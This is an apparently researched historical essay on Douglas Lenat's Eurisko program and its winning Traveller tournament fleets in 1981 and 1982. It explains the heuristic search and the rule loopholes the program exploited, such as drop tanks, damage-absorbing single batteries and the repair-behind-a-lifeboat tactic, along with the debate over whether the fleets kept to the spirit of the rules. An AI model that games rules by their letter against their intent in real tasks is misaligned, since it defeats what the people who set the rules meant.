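One of the new units, PlayTravellerFleetBattle, had no examples, so one of Eurisko's general heuristics put a task on the Games agenda to find some. Lenat therefore did not need to write a special program to start the search. He selected Games as the topic by pointing to it with the cursor. Eurisko first worked on a few tasks with higher priority, including defining the class of games that are not for two players. It then got to the Traveller task, where finding an example meant designing two fleets and having them fight. In one run, it split the Games agenda in two, with one part just for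 Traveller, and merged the parts days later when it had run out of things to try.

### The search

Lenat gave Eurisko a starting fleet that looked good to him, with 20 large, fairly fast ships that each had moderate armour, some small weapons and one huge spinal mount. This was close to both the designers' optimum and what most of the other players would bring. The first designs Eurisko had to beat therefore resembled its future opponents' fleets, which probably made the simulations better preparation than Lenat could have known.

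At first, Eurisko changed the number of ships, their sizes and their weapons at random. It used the Traveller rules to limit the changes and to discard illegal fleets before simulating battles. Each battle took 2 to 30 minutes, so this saved a lot of time.

After each battle Eurisko compared the two fleets and listed their differences. It then wrote several general rules, each enough on its own to pick the winner, and chose between them. Suppose the winning fleet had more ships, thicker armour and missiles in place of lasers. The possible rules would then be to prefer more ships, to prefer thicker armour or to prefer missiles.

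Eurisko first tested the rules on recorded battles, which was quick. If an earlier fleet had lost despite having more ships, Eurisko would discard the first rule. To decide between the other two, it would design one fleet with thick armour and lasers and another with thin armour and missiles, and have them fight. If the armoured fleet won, Eurisko would keep the rule about armour.

Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth. It treated this like a local maximum, where small changes cannot improve a design but a large one might, and tried a very different fleet next.

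The surviving rules guided later changes, making them less random. Eurisko soon found that more ships, more armour and smaller ships were improvements. Agility gradually fell as armour rose, and large numbers of small missile weapons replaced the spinal mounts. Eurisko made other discoveries by accident, such as a tiny ship that no enemy weapon could hit, which was part of an otherwise terrible fleet. Lenat saw the benefit of guided changes more directly in another of Eurisko's fields, a simulation of evolving animals, where random mutation led to almost no progress but mutation guided by heuristics led to rapid progress.

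Lenat wrote that Eurisko used no new technique to derive rules from battles. He attributed its success to its representation, which suited ship design in particular. He gave the same explanation for breaking heuristics into small slots. This explanation means that some of the useful knowledge was already in the units he had typed in, because a program can identify armour as the deciding factor only if armour is one of the things it compares.

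One weakness of the search was its choice of opponents. Each new fleet had to beat the previous one and a few random ancestors, but all of these descended from one starting design. A player in *Eurisko and TCS* points out that Traveller fleets can behave like rock, paper and scissors, so a design can be excellent against its own ancestors and still lose to an unrelated fleet. Eurisko's response to circular victories protected only partly against this, because it worked only if the search had already come across the fleets that completed the circle.

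### Lenat's reviews and the hours of work

Eurisko ran overnight on one or more Xerox 1100s, personal computers built for Lisp. Lenat went through the results in the morning, after about 12 hours of machine time. He deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". Heuristics could therefore gain Worth by picking winning designs or because Lenat understood and liked them.

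Lenat sometimes caught mistakes that Eurisko would have corrected by itself only after wasting a lot of time. He also recognised the importance of some discoveries that the program had not rated highly. He later put his own share of the credit for the win at 60%. If he did review the results every 12 machine-hours, the 1,300 processor hours he reported would mean just over a hundred reviews, or fewer if several machines ran on the same night.

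Johnson reports about 10,000 battles over a period of weeks. Spread over 1,300 hours, that is just under 8 minutes per battle, within Lenat's range of 2 to 30 minutes. The two figures are compatible, but they leave time for designing fleets and deriving rules only if the battles were somewhat shorter than that average.

The dates are harder to reconcile with the 1,300 hours. Lenat created the two printed units on 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. A single machine running day and night from then on would have logged only about 720 hours. He would have needed nearly four machines running 12 hours every night to reach 1,300. Some of the battles could have been run earlier, since the missile units he copied already existed, but a search without energy guns would have left out one of the main weapons in the game.

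The 1,300 hours may also cover more than the first tournament. Lenat wrote that Eurisko had used them "by now" in a paper that the journal received in August 1982, a month after the second tournament. Johnson's figure of 10,000 battles, however, refers to the 1981 fleet. At the minimum of 2 minutes each, those battles would have taken about 333 hours, or a month of nights on one machine. The work for 1981 could therefore have taken anywhere from a few hundred hours to the full 1,300.

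### The "nearly extreme" heuristic

Most of the rules that Eurisko derived were narrow and applied only under the 1981 regulations. One much more general rule was to choose a value close to an extreme, but not the extreme itself, in almost every decision about a Traveller fleet. Lenat gave three examples from the final fleet. Most of the ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and one weapon of each small type, instead of none or many. The fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100.

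Lenat did not say why this works, but part of the reason is probably the dice odds. In the table above, raising agility from 0 to 2 increases the average number of shots per hit from 1.4 to 2.4, while raising it from 4 to 6 increases the average from 6 to 36. The last points of a defence are worth far more than the first, so dividing the budget evenly between agility and armour is likely to give a ship two mediocre defences. It is better to buy nearly all the armour available and accept very little agility.

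This explains why extremes are good but not why the best value was just short of them. That probably depends on particular rules. For example, a ship with one weapon of a given type could lose that weapon when it was hit, unlike a ship with none.

The heuristic also made the search much smaller. If each of a ship's 50 parameters has ten possible values and Eurisko considers only the second lowest and the second highest, the number of designs falls from 10^50 to 2^50, or about 10^15. Eurisko still needed the battles to find out which end of the scale to choose for each parameter. The final fleet also included a few exceptions to the heuristic, which were specialist ships with the largest possible computer, the slowest possible engines and no armour.

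## The 1981 fleet and the loopholes it used

Game Designers' Workshop published the winning designs in 1981 in issue 10 of its magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*. The table below uses a copy from a 1995 mailing-list discussion by Munn, Clark and colleagues, in *HG Starships*. Clark owned the issue, and his summary of the printed pages lists the same six classes in the same numbers. He added that the magazine called the fleet the "most unique" but did not mention a computer.

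| Ships | Tons each | Armour | Agility | Main weapon | List price each (billion credits) | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 Eurisko | 11,100 | 18 | 2 | Many small missile batteries | 13.03 | Battle line |
| 4 Garter | 12,000 | 11 | 4 | Seven large missile batteries | 17.58 | Tanker and carrier (players' guess) |
| 4 Cisor | 19,980 | 14 | 0 | Meson gun | 22.29 | Killing heavily armoured ships (players' guess) |
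| 3 Queller | 19,600 | 11 | 0 | Particle accelerator | 27.80 | Killing enemy lifeboats (players' guess, from Lenat's description) |
| 7 Wasp | 1,000 | 18 | 6 | One large missile battery | 0.90 | Lifeboat (players' guess, from Lenat's description) |
| 3 Bee | 99 | 10 | 0 | Two tiny missile batteries | 0.13 | Unknown |

The magazine did not explain what the classes were for. Lenat described a lifeboat ship and a ship for killing enemy lifeboats without naming either class, and players later matched his descriptions to the Wasp and the Queller. Most details fit, but Lenat called the lifeboat unarmoured and purely defensive, while the Wasp has as much armour as the Eurisko class and a powerful missile battery. He also wrote that the lifeboat killer had no armour, but the Queller has 11 points. He may have been describing the designs as the program first found them. The list is better evidence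 of what he entered.

In *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a player replying to collins355 thought the Garter was a tanker, included to satisfy the rule that ships able to collect fuel from gas giants must hold at least 10% of the fleet's fuel. The numbers support this. Only streamlined ships can collect fuel, and the fleet's only streamlined ships are the Garters and Quellers. Counting external tanks, these seven ships hold 60,288 of the fleet's 562,557 tons of fuel, or 10.7%. Removing one Garter would lower the share to 9.6%, and removing one Queller would lower it to 8.9%. If the referees counted external tanks, the fleet had exactly as many of these ships as it needed.

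The Garters and Quellers also carried the ten small craft, which had no jump drives. Each Garter had room for one Wasp, and each Queller for one Wasp and one Bee. The Quellers and Cisors were just under 20,000 tons, the size at which a ship becomes easier to hit.

### Whether the fleet was within budget

At list price the 96 ships cost 1.227 trillion credits, well over the limit. But High Guard gave a 20% discount on ships built in quantity. A 200-ton trader in *Starships and Space Ships* costs 108.5 million credits when built singly, including an architect's fee of about 1%, and 85.9 million each when built in quantity.

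Taking 20% off everything brings the fleet to 981 billion credits. A player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* used a slightly stricter method, charging 80% of list price for every ship and adding 21% of the price of one ship per class to cover the full price of the first ship and the architect's fee. This brings the total to 998.6 billion, so the fleet was legal, with only 1.4 billion unspent. Nearly four-fifths of the money went on the Eurisko class.

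Players have not found a good use for the Bee. Its engines have the highest rating, but its agility is zero, probably because its computer uses most of the power. Someone in the same thread suggested that the program was using up its budget. This does not fit well, because another Wasp would have cost only 0.72 billion and been far more useful. The carriers had no berth for an eighth Wasp, though, so the Bees may just have filled the small spaces left on the Quellers.

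### Asteroids full of missiles

Of the 96 ships, 89 were hollowed-out asteroids. In High Guard, these were cheap hulls, but 35% of their volume had to stay solid rock. The rock gave 6 points of armour for free, and a designer could still add the normal maximum of 12 points at technology level 12, for a total of 18. In the player's reconstruction of a Eurisko-class ship, the hull costs 8 million credits and the added armour costs 4.3 billion, a third of the ship's list price.

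This much armour made the ships immune to most small weapons. According to a comment in Housman's draft of rule changes, a damage total of 22 did nothing. Armour added 18 to the damage roll and the penalty for small weapons added another 6, so a laser battery could not get below 26. A nuclear missile avoided the penalty and could get as low as 20, but it did surface damage only on a roll of 2 or 3, or about one hit in twelve.

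The same arithmetic favoured missiles for attack, because they were the only small weapons that could hurt a well-armoured ship. In a discussion with Spinward Flow, a player on the same forum as Pete, another player said that only missiles and spinal mounts were effective weapons, and that spinal mounts needed expensive power plants at technology level 12.

Missile launchers also reloaded automatically and never ran out, and the missiles had no weight, presumably to spare players the bookkeeping. A designer could therefore fill a ship with launchers without setting aside room for ammunition.

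The printed code for the Eurisko class normally means 29 missile batteries, but the true number was probably 54. The player who reconstructed the ship suspects that a note redefining the code was lost in printing. An 11,100-ton ship has room for 111 turrets. Two missile turrets for each of 54 batteries, plus one turret each for a laser, an energy gun and a sandcaster, make exactly 111. A ship with 54 batteries needs a crew of 133, close to the printed 131, while one with 29 needs only 108. The figure of 54 also fits Lenat's description of "50 or so weapon batteries" per ship.

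Each ship had 108 triple turrets and fired 324 missiles per round. Housman took a weight of 50 kg per missile from another Traveller rulebook, which puts the missiles for one round at 16 tons, twice the ship's cargo space.

### Weapons that took the damage

Most of the ships had one laser battery, which was nearly useless in battle. Lenat explained that it was there to absorb damage.

Under High Guard, a hit on a weapon normally knocked out one battery, but if the ship had only one battery of that type, the hit lowered that battery's factor by one instead. This was a reasonable way to wear down a ship's only gun gradually. However, Hans Rancke recalled in the discussion by Munn and colleagues that the defender chose which weapon took the hit.

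A Eurisko-class ship had a laser of factor 3 and an energy gun of factor 4, which together could absorb seven hits before the ship lost a missile battery. In the reconstruction, these two turrets together cost 5 million credits. If they had held missiles instead, they would have formed one more battery and absorbed only one hit.

Human designers used this trick too. Housman, reviewing the whole first year of tournaments, complained that designers were buying single batteries of many weapons "not to fight with" but to benefit from the rule. Some of them may have copied Lenat's fleet after July, but Housman did not present the trick as one entrant's discovery.

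### Fuel outside the hull

High Guard allowed drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship could jettison. They let a ship travel further or faster, at the risk of being stranded afterwards. Eurisko's larger ships carried all the fuel for the required jump-3 in drop tanks.

For an 11,100-ton ship, a normal jump-3 drive takes up 444 tons and its fuel 3,330 tons. With the fuel in an external drop tank, the ship had to move 16,650 tons including the tank, so it needed a larger drive of 666 tons. This still saved 3,108 tons of interior space, enough to fit the 2,886 tons of added armour. The tank for each ship cost only about 5.6 million credits.

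Kenneth Hagler, another player in the 1995 discussion, pointed out that in a longer war an enemy could shoot off the ships' tanks, without which none of them could jump, then withdraw and wait 30 days for the fleet's power plants to run out of fuel. This did not matter in the tournament, because the referees restored the winner's fleet to its original state after each battle.

The ships had probably dropped their tanks before fighting, since Lenat gave their agility as 2, and it is only 1 with the tanks attached. This makes it unlikely that the tanks also acted as armour by absorbing hits on fuel, as a player in *Software to run TCS battles for HG* believes.

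### The lifeboat and the ship that could kill it

A side that withdrew damaged ships for repairs normally had to leave others in the line and risk losing them. A ship that the enemy could not hit removed this risk because it could hold the line alone while the rest of the fleet made repairs. The battle would then effectively start again.

The Wasp, with its agility of 6, was such a ship. Its missile battery probably mattered too, because an enemy could break through to the reserve if no ship in the line could shoot, so an unarmed lifeboat might not have protected anything.

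After a lifeboat happened to outlast the rest of its fleet in a simulation, the program made a rule to include one such ship in every fleet. A more general rule then led the program to look for something that could destroy such a ship, in case an opponent used one too.

The lifeboat killer was a slow ship with the largest possible computer and one enormous particle accelerator. Most players ignored this weapon because its broad beam glanced off heavy armour, but it was very easy to aim. Lenat expected a normal warship to destroy the ship quickly, so it was worth having only against a target that almost nothing else could hit. He was "a little disappointed" that none of the other entrants had brought a lifeboat.

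The existence of the Queller also shows that the Wasp was vulnerable. One of the players debating with Spinward Flow thinks a few large missile batteries or particle accelerators would have destroyed it quickly. If so, the repair tactic depended on the opponent having neither. Housman's draft confirms that ordinary weapons could not hit some ships and that only a spinal mount could destroy them, but it does not identify whose ships they were.

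### The crew of 101

In High Guard, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. A crew of 370 fell to 100, and a crew of 82 fell to 10. This simple rule made each hit serious without counting individual casualties. According to Lenat, Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Without the two extra people, the same hit would have left a crew of 10.

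None of the crew sizes in the surviving list is 101. The Eurisko class has a crew of 131, the Garter 170, the Queller 263, the Wasp 19 and the Bee 2. The Cisor's figure is missing, but it is unlikely to be 101. The Cisor has the same engine ratings as the Eurisko class but is 1.8 times as large, and scaling up the engineers and service crew from the reconstructed Eurisko class gives about 94 people before counting bridge officers or gunners.

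Lenat did not say which year the trick came from. He described it after discussing both tournaments, so it could belong to the 1982 fleet or to a design he never entered. There is no evidence that it helped him win in 1981.

### Why 96 ships beat 20

Lenat gave these figures for a typical battle against a conventional fleet:

| Stage | Eurisko's ships | Enemy ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
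| After one exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After two | 70 | 11 |
| After four | 46 | 1 |

A fifth exchange destroyed the last enemy ship. Eurisko's fleet lost 15 ships and sank five in the first exchange, but its ships were much cheaper. A Eurisko-class ship cost 10.4 billion credits after the discount, while the budget allowed a fleet of 20 to cost 50 billion per ship. Eurisko's 15 losses were worth about 156 billion, against 250 billion for the enemy's five. A huge spinal mount could sink a ship with a single shot, but its excess power was wasted on a small, cheap target.

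Pete attributes the victory to Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. The law applies when every ship can fire at any enemy ship. A side's fighting strength is then the number of enemy ships each of its ships sinks per round, multiplied by the square of its fleet size. Fleet size is squared because a larger fleet fires more shots and takes longer to destroy.

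Suppose one side has E ships that each sink *a* enemies per round, and the other has B ships that each sink *b*. The first side loses *b*B ships per round and the second loses *a*E. If the rounds are short, the difference between *a*E² and *b*B² stays constant, so the side with the larger value still has ships when the other has none.

The following calculation is this report's own, based on Lenat's figures. In the first exchange, the enemy's 20 ships sank 15, or 0.75 each. Eurisko's 96 ships sank 5, or 0.052 each. The strengths are:

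- Eurisko's fleet: 0.052 × 96² ≈ 480
- The enemy: 0.75 × 20² = 300

Each enemy ship was about 14 times as effective as one of Eurisko's. But Eurisko had 4.8 times as many ships, and the square of 4.8 is 23. With the same kill rates, about 76 ships would have been an even match for the enemy's 20.

The margin was probably smaller than this, because not all 96 ships were firing. Lenat wrote that the specialist ships did not need to enter the line in this kind of battle. If only the 75 Eurisko-class ships fought, each sank an average of 0.067 enemies in the first exchange, and the strengths are 375 and 300. This also fits the second exchange better, since the 60 remaining ships sank four enemies, again an average of 0.067 each.

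The later figures do not fit as well. Between the second and fourth exchanges, Eurisko lost 24 ships. The enemy had 11 ships left, so even if it had lost none, each would have had to sink more than one per round. Lenat's numbers may be rough, or some of Eurisko's ships may already have been badly damaged. Accumulated damage would also explain why Eurisko's fleet sank ten ships in those two exchanges, when about seven would be expected from its first-round kill rate.

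Numbers would not have been enough against every kind of fleet. Each ship could carry only one spinal mount, so Phil Pugliese, also in the 1995 discussion, came to favour fleets with as many spinal meson guns as possible. Many small ships with one meson gun each might have combined Eurisko's advantage in numbers with a weapon that Eurisko's armour could not stop.

### The matches in San Mateo

The abstract of an earlier Eurisko report, quoted in *Rules and Game Conventions*, dates the design work to June 1981 and places the tournament at Dunfey's Hotel in San Mateo. Lenat's fleet won all six rounds and rarely had to fight for long.

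According to Johnson, the battle that ended with 46 ships against one was the first of the tournament. Lenat's second opponent did some calculations and resigned before anyone fired. The next opponents gave up during the first or second exchange. Lenat called the 96-against-20 battle the most common pattern in the tournament, but from these accounts, only the first match seems to have followed it to the end. Most of Lenat's battles took a few minutes, while most battles in the tournament took two to four hours.

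In the final, Lenat faced a fleet much like his own, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. It was less extreme, though, and had no very agile ships and nothing that could hit one. Lenat told his opponent that if his own fleet started to lose, he would leave only his fast ship in the line, withdraw the others for repairs and start again, repeating this until the battle was going his way. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

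This threat was particularly strong against a fleet with few large weapons. Small missiles mostly cause damage that a ship can repair, so Lenat could have interrupted a losing battle and repaired much of the damage. His opponent could have withdrawn ships too, but this would not have stopped the battle, because any ships he left behind to protect them would have been easy to hit.

The runner-up had also decided on heavy armour and small weapons, which matters when judging the program's originality. The idea also appeared outside San Mateo. Housman wrote at the end of 1981 that "Rocks" had won that year's tournaments and that the nuclear missile was the best weapon. Lenat's fleet differed in taking the idea further and in having specialist ships that protected it against a fleet of the same kind.

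*Note to Self* names the year's other champions as Martin Misciagna in New Jersey and Mike Moline in Wisconsin. It describes their fleets as conventional and assumes that Lenat would have beaten them. If Housman was right that asteroids won several tournaments, at least one of those fleets may have been closer to Lenat's. Housman confirms that there was more than one tournament that year, but *Note to Self* is the only source for the two other national events and for the absence of a play-off.

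### Whether the fleet was fair

Players still disagree about the drop tanks. In Pete's thread, a player called jec10 argues that the referees should never have accepted the fleet, because it could not realistically meet the jump requirement. In jec10's view, the fleet won more because it followed the letter of the rules while violating their principle than because of the program's long search for good designs.

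Carlobrand, another player in the thread, replies that the squadron had to be capable of jump-3 and that it was. The booklet did not require it to be able to leave again. Carlobrand also thinks a fleet cannot fairly be rejected as unrealistic in a game with unlimited missiles, and that referees who invent a requirement after seeing the entries will look biased.

Large drop tanks had precedents. A player in *What is a Safari Ship?* points to the Gazelle, a warship that the game's publisher had described before the tournament. Its drop tanks added about two-thirds to the tonnage of its hull. Those on a later version of the Gazelle, in High Guard itself, added a third, and those on the Eurisko class added half.

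Another objection in the same discussion was that the tanks should have counted towards the ship's size, which would have required a crew of 193. AnotherDilbert answered that the ship was still 11,100 tons and needed a bridge and crew only for that size. High Guard's own example works the same way.

There is therefore a good case that the fleet kept to the rules. The better complaint is that the tournament restored the winner's fleet after every battle. One player in *What is a Safari Ship?* suggests that the survivors should have had to jump to another star system for the next match. Under that rule, Lenat's fleet would have won the first battle but been unable to reach the second.

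The lifeboat tactic has fewer defenders. Pete accepts the drop tanks but considers the tactic "way over the line", although he admits a lawyer could make a case for it under the rules. In the debate with Spinward Flow, another player says the opponent should have expected very agile ships and brought something to deal with them. Lenat had done this by including the Quellers.

Lenat relied on the lifeboat only in the final. His five earlier opponents lost or resigned without it, so banning the tactic would not have saved the conventional fleets. Pete wishes the referee had forbidden it and made the two finalists fight. He thinks Lenat might still have won, and the four Cisors would have helped, since their meson guns could bypass the other fleet's armour.

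## The 1982 rules, the second fleet and Lenat's withdrawal

For the 1982 tournament the organisers banned repairs during a battle, which made the lifeboat tactic nearly worthless. A ship that nothing could hit might still hold the line alone, but the ships behind it would return to the fight still damaged. Lenat wrote that the tournament directors were chagrined to see such a bizarre fleet win, and that they changed the rules to eliminate what Eurisko had found. His only example of a rule change was the repair ban.

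The highest permitted technology level also rose from 12 to 13, and Lenat mentioned in passing that large weapons had become much cheaper. The higher technology level may explain the lower prices, since in *High Guard III* the smallest meson gun costs less than a quarter as much at level 13 as at level 12.

According to a player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, the original booklet set the technology limit at level 12 for 1981, level 13 for 1982 and level 14 for 1983. The new level was therefore not a response to Lenat's victory.

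Even the repair ban had other motives. Housman had proposed it in his draft at the end of 1981 because he found the repair rules clumsy and unrealistically fast. He also wanted to shorten games that ran for hundreds of rounds. His draft does not mention Lenat or Eurisko, though it would have closed or narrowed most of the loopholes in the 1981 fleet:

| Loophole in 1981 | Housman's proposal | What happened in 1982 |
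|---|---|---|
| Repairs behind a lifeboat ship | No repairs in tournament play | Adopted, according to Lenat |
| Ships that nothing could hit | An unmodified roll of 12 always hits a fighter | Unknown |
| Unlimited, weightless missiles | Ten rounds' supply in each turret, with further missiles taking up space | Unknown |
| Single batteries that absorb several hits | One hit destroys a turret battery, except on very small ships | Unknown |
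| Fuel in drop tanks | The fleet must include tugs that can move the tanks | Tanks still allowed; no record of a tug rule |

The missile limit would have done little against Lenat's first fleet, because its battles typically lasted five exchanges of fire. The rule on single batteries would have hurt it more. The laser and energy gun on each Eurisko-class ship could together absorb seven hits in 1981, but only two under the draft rules.

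Housman also wanted to help the large ships. He thought small hits wore down spinal mounts too quickly for their price, so he proposed that only the 11th weapon hit and every 20th one after it should affect them. He had tried all his changes in consolation rounds, and would use them in regular play only once they were official. The draft is therefore good evidence of what the organisers were considering, but not of the rules Lenat faced in July.

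The rules allowed drop tanks until 1983. Lenat listed their elimination among the changes planned for that July, and Tom R, a Traveller player, quotes an entry about them from the published corrections to the booklet. The entry is narrower than Lenat's description, because it bars only fleets that rely on drop tanks to meet the jump requirement. A fleet would still be able to carry them for extra range.

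### Fast ships without armour

The second tournament took place over the 4 July weekend of 1982 at the University of Maryland in Baltimore, again with six single-elimination rounds. Lenat's new fleet was nearly the opposite of the old one. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. It still had no large weapons, and experienced players again jeered at it for this.

Lenat did not explain why speed had replaced armour, but the higher technology level may be one reason. One player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* points out that power is much cheaper at level 13, and agility depends on spare power. Armour would also have been less worth buying if cheaper spinal mounts led to more meson guns, which armour does not stop.

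One type of ship had practically no defence and, in Lenat's words, "filled a key role in the final fleet". He apparently meant the same type when he credited the fleet's "offensive ships" with winning the final, where their presence led his opponent to resign without firing. He did not describe their weapons or say what the opponent feared. They may have carried large weapons, since Lenat also described the 1981 fleet as having practically none, although seven of its 96 ships had spinal mounts.

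No full list of the 1982 fleet has turned up. Pete started his thread partly to look for one, and *Note to Self* reports another unsuccessful search. The number of ships is also uncertain. Pete is almost sure the fleet was another swarm, but Lenat's paper gives no figure.

Without a list, players have relied on memory and sometimes swapped the two years. In *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, a thread started by doomhunk, one player remembers tiny, agile ships in 1981 and heavily armoured ones in 1982, when Eurisko supposedly lost about three ships in the whole event. He also remembers a rule that barred only Eurisko from building small craft. Another player doubts that this rule existed, and the first player certainly misremembers the rulebook, since he names a later edition of Traveller.

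Some players also believe that the 1982 fleet again consisted of hollowed-out asteroids. This is hard to reconcile with Lenat's description, because the rock in such a hull provides 6 points of armour even if the designer adds none. Lenat's description is the better source because he wrote it within months of the tournament.

### What the program could reuse

Many of Eurisko's best designs and design rules from 1981 were illegal or useless under the 1982 rules. For example, a rule to include one lifeboat ship in every fleet had little value without repairs, and the preference for more armour was now counterproductive. Lenat said that most of the general heuristics about the game remained valid, and credited the "nearly extreme" heuristic with quickly producing the ship with practically no defence.

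That heuristic could still apply if the whole design was reversed, because it recommends a value near one end of the scale without specifying which end. Eurisko had put armour near the top and agility near the bottom in 1981, and it could do the opposite in 1982 under the same heuristic. But the program seems to have gone further than the heuristic recommends, since a ship with no armour is at the end of the scale rather than near it.

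Lenat told Johnson that the organisers did not announce the final rules until "a week or so" before the 1982 tournament. He said the program could not have found a winning fleet in that time in the first year. He took the second win as evidence that what Eurisko had learned from one set of rules made it faster under another.

In a week, one machine running 12 hours a night could fight about 170 battles at 30 minutes each or 2,500 at two minutes each, compared with some 10,000 in the first search. But Lenat sometimes used several machines, and four of them running two-minute battles could have matched the earlier total in a week. He did not report how many machines or battles he used in 1982.

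He also had more than a week's warning of some of the changes. The booklet had already given the new technology level. The surviving copy of Housman's draft has a file date of 4 February 1982 and comes from a Stanford computer directory bearing Lenat's initials. Two commentators, identified only as BE and THS, had added notes to the draft, and BE referred to conversations with Housman. Lenat's group could have started testing fleets against the likely rules five months before the tournament, although there is no record that it did.

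Some of the saving would have come from work unrelated to learned heuristics. Lenat had typed in the 146 Traveller units in 1981, and the battle simulator already worked. The "nearly extreme" ship is a plausible case of transfer, but Lenat reported no comparison of the 1982 search with and without the learned heuristics, so how much time they saved is unknown.

### The story of the ships that sank themselves

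In a popular version of the 1982 victory, Eurisko destroyed its own damaged ships to keep the rest of the fleet fast. The story seems to come from a much later interview that Lenat gave the journalist Malcolm Gladwell for a 2009 *New Yorker* article. *Rules and Game Conventions* quotes from the article's passage on the tournament. Lenat told Gladwell that the new rules had made the fleet's agility count in battle, so Eurisko had any damaged ship sink itself, which brought the fleet's agility back up.

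This appears to be the earliest version with a named witness, and it dates from 27 years after the event. The player who started *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* also tells the story, but the *Technology Review* passage he quotes does not include it. A player quoted on a later page of Pete's thread lists shooting one's own slowest ship among Lenat's tricks, but also gives no source.

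None of the main accounts from the 1980s includes the story. Lenat's paper and Johnson's profile both omit it, although Lenat was listing Eurisko's loopholes and this would have been one of the most striking. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler mentions only that the rules changed and that a very different fleet won again. Nick copied out Drexler's account for other players in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*. Lenat's memory of the fleets was also unreliable in 2009, when he told Gladwell that the 1981 ships had no defence, although most of them had 18 points of armour.

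Players who know the printed rules also object that the rules contain no provision for scuttling a ship. One of them in Pete's thread concludes that the tournament must have had special rules or a referee's ruling on the day. Pete agrees, and suggests how scuttling might have helped. Agility helps a fleet win the initiative and choose the range. If Lenat's ships relied on weapons that worked only at short range, such as energy guns, they needed the initiative every round, and slow, damaged ships would have put it at risk.

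Housman's draft is a better basis for the story than the printed rules. One proposal would let a player abandon a damaged ship, which would then stop counting in the battle. BE wrote in a note that a fleet's agility should depend only on the ships taking part. Together, the two changes would produce the effect Lenat described without anyone having to blow up a ship.

The draft also made a fleet's overall agility more valuable. It allowed ships to "strafe" the enemy's reserve if their agility was at least 2 higher than the enemy fleet's. Since agility cannot exceed 6, no one could strafe a fleet with an agility of 5 or 6. Suppose a fleet has 85 ships with an agility of 6 and five damaged ships with an agility of 3. If the fleet's agility is that of its least agile ship, the enemy can strafe its reserve, and abandoning the five ships prevents this. If the fleet's agility is an average, it is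 already 5.8, and abandoning them gains almost nothing.

The repair ban would have made such a sacrifice more sensible. In 1981 a player could withdraw a slow ship and repair its engines, but in 1982 it would stay slow for the rest of the battle. Under the draft, however, if a battle ended without a clear winner, the side that had lost the smaller share of its fleet's value would win, and an abandoned ship counted as a loss at its full original price. A player would therefore abandon ships only if he expected to win outright.

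All this makes the story possible but does not show that it happened. There is no evidence that the organisers adopted the rules on abandonment or strafing for the 1982 tournament. If Lenat's fleet did sacrifice ships, it did so in an earlier round, because the final ended before anyone fired. It is somewhat more likely that the rules rewarded fleet agility than that Lenat sacrificed ships, since such a reward would help explain why he brought such fast ones. But cheaper power would also help explain this, and the change in technology level is well documented.

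### The request not to return

When Lenat revised his paper in October 1982, he still intended to compete in 1983. He expected the rule changes, including a ban on drop tanks, to force a complete redesign, and wrote, "We look forward to the new challenge."

By August 1984, when Johnson published his profile, Lenat had withdrawn. He told Johnson that the organisers were very unhappy about the second win and "basically asked us not to compete again". He said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, which he did not want. He most likely gave up his plans between October 1982 and July 1983. The organisers could have made the request earlier, but that would make his cheerful remark about the next tournament hard to explain.

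Later versions are often harsher. In the *Technology Review* passage, the organisers threaten to cancel if Lenat enters at all, while Johnson and Drexler both write that they threatened to cancel if he entered and won. Doomhunk remembers an outright ban. Others in that thread say that someone persuaded Lenat to stay away, and one has read that he received the honorary title of "Grand Admiral of the Imperium" in return. This last claim is doubtful, because Lenat reported in his paper that he became an honorary admiral after the 1981 win, while he was still planning to enter again.

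One player in the same thread finds the request understandable, because the tournament existed for people to enjoy a game and Lenat was in effect using the other entrants as subjects in a computer science experiment. The player compares it to finding a professional baseball team in an office softball league, which might be fun once but not every year.

No explanation from the organisers has surfaced. Players in Pete's thread thought that Loren Wiseman of Game Designers' Workshop would have been the person to ask, and remembered discussions he had taken part in. Pete found a comment by Wiseman on another publisher's forum that he called interesting, but did not quote it or say what it was about. Members of doomhunk's thread planned to ask Marc Miller, Traveller's designer, but the thread ends without his answer. The claim that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments therefore rests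 on Lenat's word.

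## What Lenat concluded, and his exchange with critics

In *EURISKO*, Lenat wrote that the program had found anomalies in the Traveller rules, lucky interactions between them, and unrealistic loopholes that the designers had not foreseen. His example was the crew of 101, which exploited the game's simple rule for casualties. He expected few of the findings to apply to real naval design.

The game's unreality did not trouble Lenat, because his goal was to win a tournament and not to "break new ground in real warfare". He thought it had even helped. Any hundred-page model of the real world has gaps and flaws, and people had hardly begun to search for them in this one. Most designers relied on what is true of real warships, while Eurisko had no common sense to mislead it. Lenat suggested, half seriously, that the first sign that the program had "arrived" might be that it failed to win.

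The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The 1981 runner-up, a human with common sense, brought a similar fleet, and other human designers also used single weapons to absorb damage. So people could find such loopholes too, although a lack of preconceptions may have helped Eurisko exploit them further.

### What the loopholes were evidence for

In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat used two of the Traveller tricks to argue that one heuristic can work in unrelated fields. The heuristic, R7, is to take anything that has two inputs of the same kind and study what happens when the inputs are identical. In arithmetic, this turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. In a crime story, it makes the thief and the investigator the same person.

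In Traveller, a fighter normally needs a carrier, and R7 led to the idea of making the fighter its own carrier. The fighter would have just enough equipment to reach the battle, then jettison it. Fleets also had to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders. R7 led to the idea of using warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships in the line could trade places with fresh ones behind.

The second trick fits the Garter class, which probably served as the fleet's tanker but also had seven large missile batteries. The first is harder to place, since all ten small craft on the 1981 list lacked jump drives and travelled in carriers. Lenat may have meant the Eurisko class, which jumped using fuel from tanks that it then dropped. He admitted that Eurisko had found the self-carrying fighter more or less by accident and had not recognized its significance. R7 may therefore describe that trick better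 than it explains how the program found it.

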